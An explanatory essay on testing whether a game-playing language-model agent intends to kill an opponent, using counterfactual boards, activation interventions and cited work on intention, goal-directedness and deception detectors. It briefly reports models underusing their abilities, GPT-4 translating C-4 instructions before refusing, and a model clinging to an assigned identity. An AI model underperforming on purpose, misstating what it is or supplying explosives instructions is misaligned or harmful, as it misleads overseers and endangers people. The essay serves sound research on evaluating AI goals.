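A model following the rule "bomb anyone in a dead end" would also have to register exits, so it could pass this test on ordinary boards. Boards with old bombs are harder for it because the walls alone do not determine whether B can escape. A further test would check whether the model compares options. Suppose A could bomb B from either of two cells. A planner has to work out B's escape set for both bombs, so the tester can probe for the escape set of the rejected bomb and then alter it. If making that bomb look deadly leads the model to choose it, the model was comparing the two.

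An intervention that changes nothing would be harder to interpret, as it was for Cao and for gpt-oss-20b. The tester can at least test the method on something the model must be taking into account, such as whether a blast will reach its own cell. If that intervention changes the move and the one on B's exits does not, the model is more likely to be ignoring those exits.

These experiments require access to the model's weights, because the tester has to run the network and alter its activations partway through. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-20b or Gemma. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, outsiders can see just its input and output text, so the company would have to run the experiments itself or give someone else access to the weights.

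## When is it justified to say that the agent intended something?

Agent A stands at the mouth of a dead end, and its opponent, B, is inside. A wooden wall is next to A, and A can see a power-up on the other side. A lays a bomb and walks off. The wall burns down and B dies.

This could have been an accident, if A bombs every wooden wall it comes to and B was in the way. It could have been a reflex, if A bombs any opponent closely surrounded by walls without working out whether the opponent can escape. A could also have planned the bomb to get the power-up, as in the first section's example, with B's death only a side-effect. Or A could have laid the bomb because it would kill B.

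Counterfactual checks can distinguish between these accounts. The table shows what A should do under each one, assuming that every bomb carries some risk, so A has no reason to lay one without some benefit.

| Change | Accident | Reflex | Plan to get the power-up | Intention to kill B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B stands somewhere else | Bombs | Does not | Bombs | Does not |
| The power-up is gone | Bombs | Bombs | Does not | Bombs |
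| B has a distant exit it can reach in time | Bombs | Bombs | Bombs | Does not |
| Another bomb is certain to kill B anyway | Bombs | Bombs | Bombs | Does not |

Moving B separates an accident from a reflex, and removing the power-up separates both from a plan to get it. The distant exit separates an intention to kill B from the other three accounts. The last row tests for a more precise rule, "bomb anyone who cannot escape in time". An agent following it would spare B when there was an exit but still bomb B when B was already doomed.

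These tests assume a particular idea of intention, and theories differ on how much an agent needs in order to have an intention.

### Intention as a way of predicting

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) approaches this question by describing three ways a player can try to predict a chess computer's next move. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the state of the machine's parts. The *design stance* assumes the machine works as designed, so a player who has the program can predict the move by following its instructions. The *intentional stance* treats the machine as rational. The player ascribes goals and information to it, then works out which move would serve those goals best. Dennett thought the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for the first two stances to be practical.

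Ten years later, Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that all a system needs to have beliefs and desires is for the intentional stance to reliably predict its behaviour. Anything seems to meet this condition, even a lectern, which behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett replied that ascribing a desire to the lectern gains us nothing, because we already knew it would stay put. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance gives us predictions we have no other practical way of making. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

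On this view, A intended to kill B if "A wants B dead" predicts A's play better than other descriptions do. "It bombs any enemy next to it" predicts SimpleAgent's play better, because it also covers the bombs that SimpleAgent lays beside enemies who can easily walk away. Nobody can read a language model's rules as they can SimpleAgent's, so the intentional stance may be the best tool we have. But the bomb in the dead end doesn't test it, because we knew about the bomb before we ascribed the goal, just as we knew that the lectern would stay put.

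*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter "unity condition": intentional concepts are legitimate only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have little in common. SimpleAgent's attacks all have the same trigger, an enemy in the next cell. Suppose instead that A bombs dead ends, kicks bombs down corridors, steps into B's path to cancel B's moves, and waits near a power-up until B comes for it. No single feature of the board triggers all of these actions, but they can all be explained by saying that A wants B dead.

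### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between such descriptions into a calculation. They describe a *device* by how it responds to its inputs, for example "if there is a wall in front, turn right". They describe an *agent* by its goal, and assume that it usually takes one of the best actions for reaching that goal. They give the two kinds of explanation equal odds at the start, then compare how probable each makes the observed moves:

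P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

This is the likelihood comparison from the section on replays, except that each side is now an average over many possible goals or devices.

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. The possible devices chose a direction using only the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a device was unlikely to get there at all.

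In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation favoured the agent explanation if the goal could change on the way, but the device explanation if the goal had to stay fixed. The result therefore depends on which goals and devices the observer considers.

The bomb in the dead end could come from a device that follows the rule "bomb anyone with walls close around them" or from an agent whose goal is to kill B. Both explanations predict the bomb, so the odds between them shift only in positions where they predict different moves.

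An agent in this sense does not have to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go well even without the program's search. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A language model that traps opponents by reflex could count as an agent for the same reason, so evidence that it has a goal does not show that it plans.

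### Would A still lay the bomb if B were going to die anyway?

The last row of the opening table comes from the causal definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it guaranteed the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would.

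In symbols, let U be the agent's total score, π the policy it chose, and π̂ an alternative policy. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if, for some alternative,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes is enough. E stands for the expected value. The full definition also rules out cases in which the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did.

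Here is an invented example with numbers. Laying the bomb costs A 0.1 points in risk, and walking away is worth nothing in itself.

| Value of B's death to A | Value of the power-up | Lay the bomb | Walk away, death guaranteed | Walk away, power-up guaranteed | Walk away, both guaranteed | A intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The power-up |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | B's death |
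| 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | Both |

In the bottom row, guaranteeing only B's death or only the power-up does not make walking away as good as laying the bomb, because A laid it to get both. In the top row, B's death is a side-effect, even if A foresaw it. Some legal definitions count an almost certain side-effect as "indirect intent", but the definition used here does not, so anyone who says that A intended to kill B should specify which sense they mean.

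We can't look up how much B's death is worth to A, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the tester fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always finds the best policy and changes it only for a strictly higher score.

Researchers applied the behavioural version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in front of one of these agents, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in various places changed course.

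Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word but went on if the user said "apple", so it was not just reacting to any mention of fruit. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against being harmless, in which case the intention may have been real.

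Telling a language model that B is doomed could also give a misleading result, because the sentence itself may change how the model plays. Removing B from the board doesn't work either. SimpleAgent would stop bombing because no enemy was next to it, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had intended to kill B. A better test leaves B in place and adds a second bomb that B cannot escape. This bomb must not threaten A, because SimpleAgent's first rule would then make it run away, which would also look like a change of policy. On this board, SimpleAgent still bombs B, but an agent that only wanted B dead has no reason to, unless the game awards points for making the kill.

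### How much of its ability does the agent use?

An agent can have a goal without doing all it can to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define *goal-directedness* as the degree to which an agent uses the abilities it has in pursuit of a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

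An agent that does no better than random play scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1. Suppose we tell A to trap B on a set of test boards. Random play succeeds 10 per cent of the time, A's component skills predict a success rate of 70 per cent, and A achieves 40 per cent. Its goal-directedness is then

(40 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 0.5

so A uses half of its available ability. The result is sensitive to the prediction. If A's skills were good enough for only 50 per cent, the same play would score 0.75.

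To make such predictions, Everitt and colleagues test each skill separately and then simulate an agent that uses all of them fully. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using imprecise measurements that it can repeat. They recorded the model's error when it only had to estimate a block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of this size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

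Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025, all now old, did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its score, but the score stayed well below what its skills predicted.

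A model could also be goal-directed without fully succeeding. No model was perfect at planning and building two towers of equal height, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to doing as well as their skills allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait, although all four tasks involved blocks.

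In a bomb-placing game, the component skills would include finding B's escape set, finding A's own, and carrying out a chosen bomb placement and retreat. A low score would not show that A had no goal, because the measure covers only the goal the tester sets, and A might have been prioritising its own survival. The tester also has to choose the goal carefully, because when waiting is the best reply to a rival that tends to blow itself up, an agent that waits may score low on kills but high on wins.

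### Which goal, and which beliefs?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse heading for a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, A would lay the bomb whether it wanted B dead, wanted to be the last player alive, or wanted the corridor to itself.

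They also object that causal models of this kind usually include only one agent that makes choices. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This matters less in the dead end, where B has no good moves left, than in the open, where up to four players react to each other.

They also don't expect to find goals by looking inside a network, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given a network's weights could not identify which task the network had learned. This is only weak evidence against the probes described in the last section, which read the activations of a single running network.

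Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the model researchers have chosen for it. They accept that such scores can still be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. Dennett similarly allowed that two interpretations of the same person might be about equally good. In practice, we should not ascribe a more specific goal than our tests can distinguish. If we have tested A only on boards where killing B also wins the game, we can't say that A wanted to kill B rather than to win.

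*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a further problem with language models. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can be fairly sure that an animal wants food and safety, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. But we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. If A bombs B even though B has an exit, A may have wanted B dead and mistaken the exit for a wall, or it may have seen the exit and laid the bomb to get the power-up.

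We can ask the model in a separate conversation whether B has an exit, but Smith and colleagues warn that a model's beliefs can change with the context. When they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think the instructions changed what it believed about itself. In less plausible scenarios, Gemini nearly always dropped its assigned character once they told it to stop roleplaying. Games have an advantage over conversation because the agent acts as well as talks, so we can check what it says against what it does.

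### Why more games cannot settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not reveal its goals. The paper divides an agent into a *reward function*, which specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

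Suppose that A bombs B on every board where B cannot escape in time, and on no others. The following explanations all fit:

- A wants B dead and chooses well.
- A wants B alive and always chooses the worst action for that goal.
- A wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- A values each of these moves for its own sake.

They predict the same move on every possible board, so no altered board can separate them.

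Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as we normally would, doesn't help here. Reversing both the goal and the way of choosing makes a description barely longer, so the explanation on which A wants B alive is about as simple as the one on which A wants B dead. The fixed rule is close to the simplest possible explanation, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy.

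Evidence from inside the network can help because it provides information that the policy doesn't. For instance, if changing the network's estimate of B's exits changes its move, a fixed rule that ignores exits no longer explains the move well. But this evidence doesn't rule out the reversed goal, because picking the highest score is the same calculation as reversing the sign of every score and picking the lowest.

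Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these. They argue that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about what others want. We might assume that a language model doesn't systematically choose the worst action. If the model did well at other tasks whose goals we had stated, that would support this assumption, although we would then be assuming that it had adopted those goals.

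Another reply is that we don't need to distinguish between explanations that always predict the same behaviour. Smith and colleagues apply this view to mental states in general, and hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. If "A wants B dead" correctly predicts what A does on new boards, against new rivals and under new scoring rules, then someone playing against A needs no further explanation of A's behaviour.

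A developer who wants to change A may need to know its goal as well as predict its behaviour. If A wants B dead, improving how it chooses without changing that goal will make it better at killing B. If A wants B alive and has been choosing badly, the same improvement will lead it to protect B. Armstrong and Mindermann had a similar problem in mind when they wrote about machines that infer what people want in order to act on it. Some philosophers also hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents it, so on their view even perfect prediction of A's behaviour would not be enough to show that A has beliefs.

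### Choosing words that fit the evidence

For most purposes, we can assume that A is not systematically choosing the worst action, state that assumption, and use the strongest wording that the tests support. Each row below also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

| Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "A placed a bomb that trapped B" | The replay shows that the bomb emptied B's escape set, and the log shows that the model chose the move |
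| "A tends to bomb opponents in dead ends" | A bombs more often when the exit is sealed, across many layouts |
| "A takes its opponent's escape routes into account" | A responds correctly to distant exits and shortened fuses on unfamiliar boards |
| "A bombed B in order to kill it" | A usually leaves B alone if B is going to die anyway, but not after an irrelevant change |
| "A planned to trap B" | Changes to A's written reasoning or its activations show that it compared the bomb with other moves by what they would do to B |

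Even if A planned to trap B, that is weak evidence about the model's character. The game rewards A for killing B, and B is only a piece on a board, so the plan is no more a sign of cruelty than a plan to capture a queen in chess.

In CoinRun, an agent whose goal was the coin and an agent whose goal was the end of the level behaved the same way until researchers moved the coin. In most bomb-placing games, "get rid of rivals" and "do what the rules reward" also lead to the same moves. Before calling a model ruthless, we would have to test it in settings where the rules do not reward harming anyone, because there the two goals lead to different moves. One such setting would not be enough, since even for goal-directedness, Everitt and colleagues would ideally want hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.
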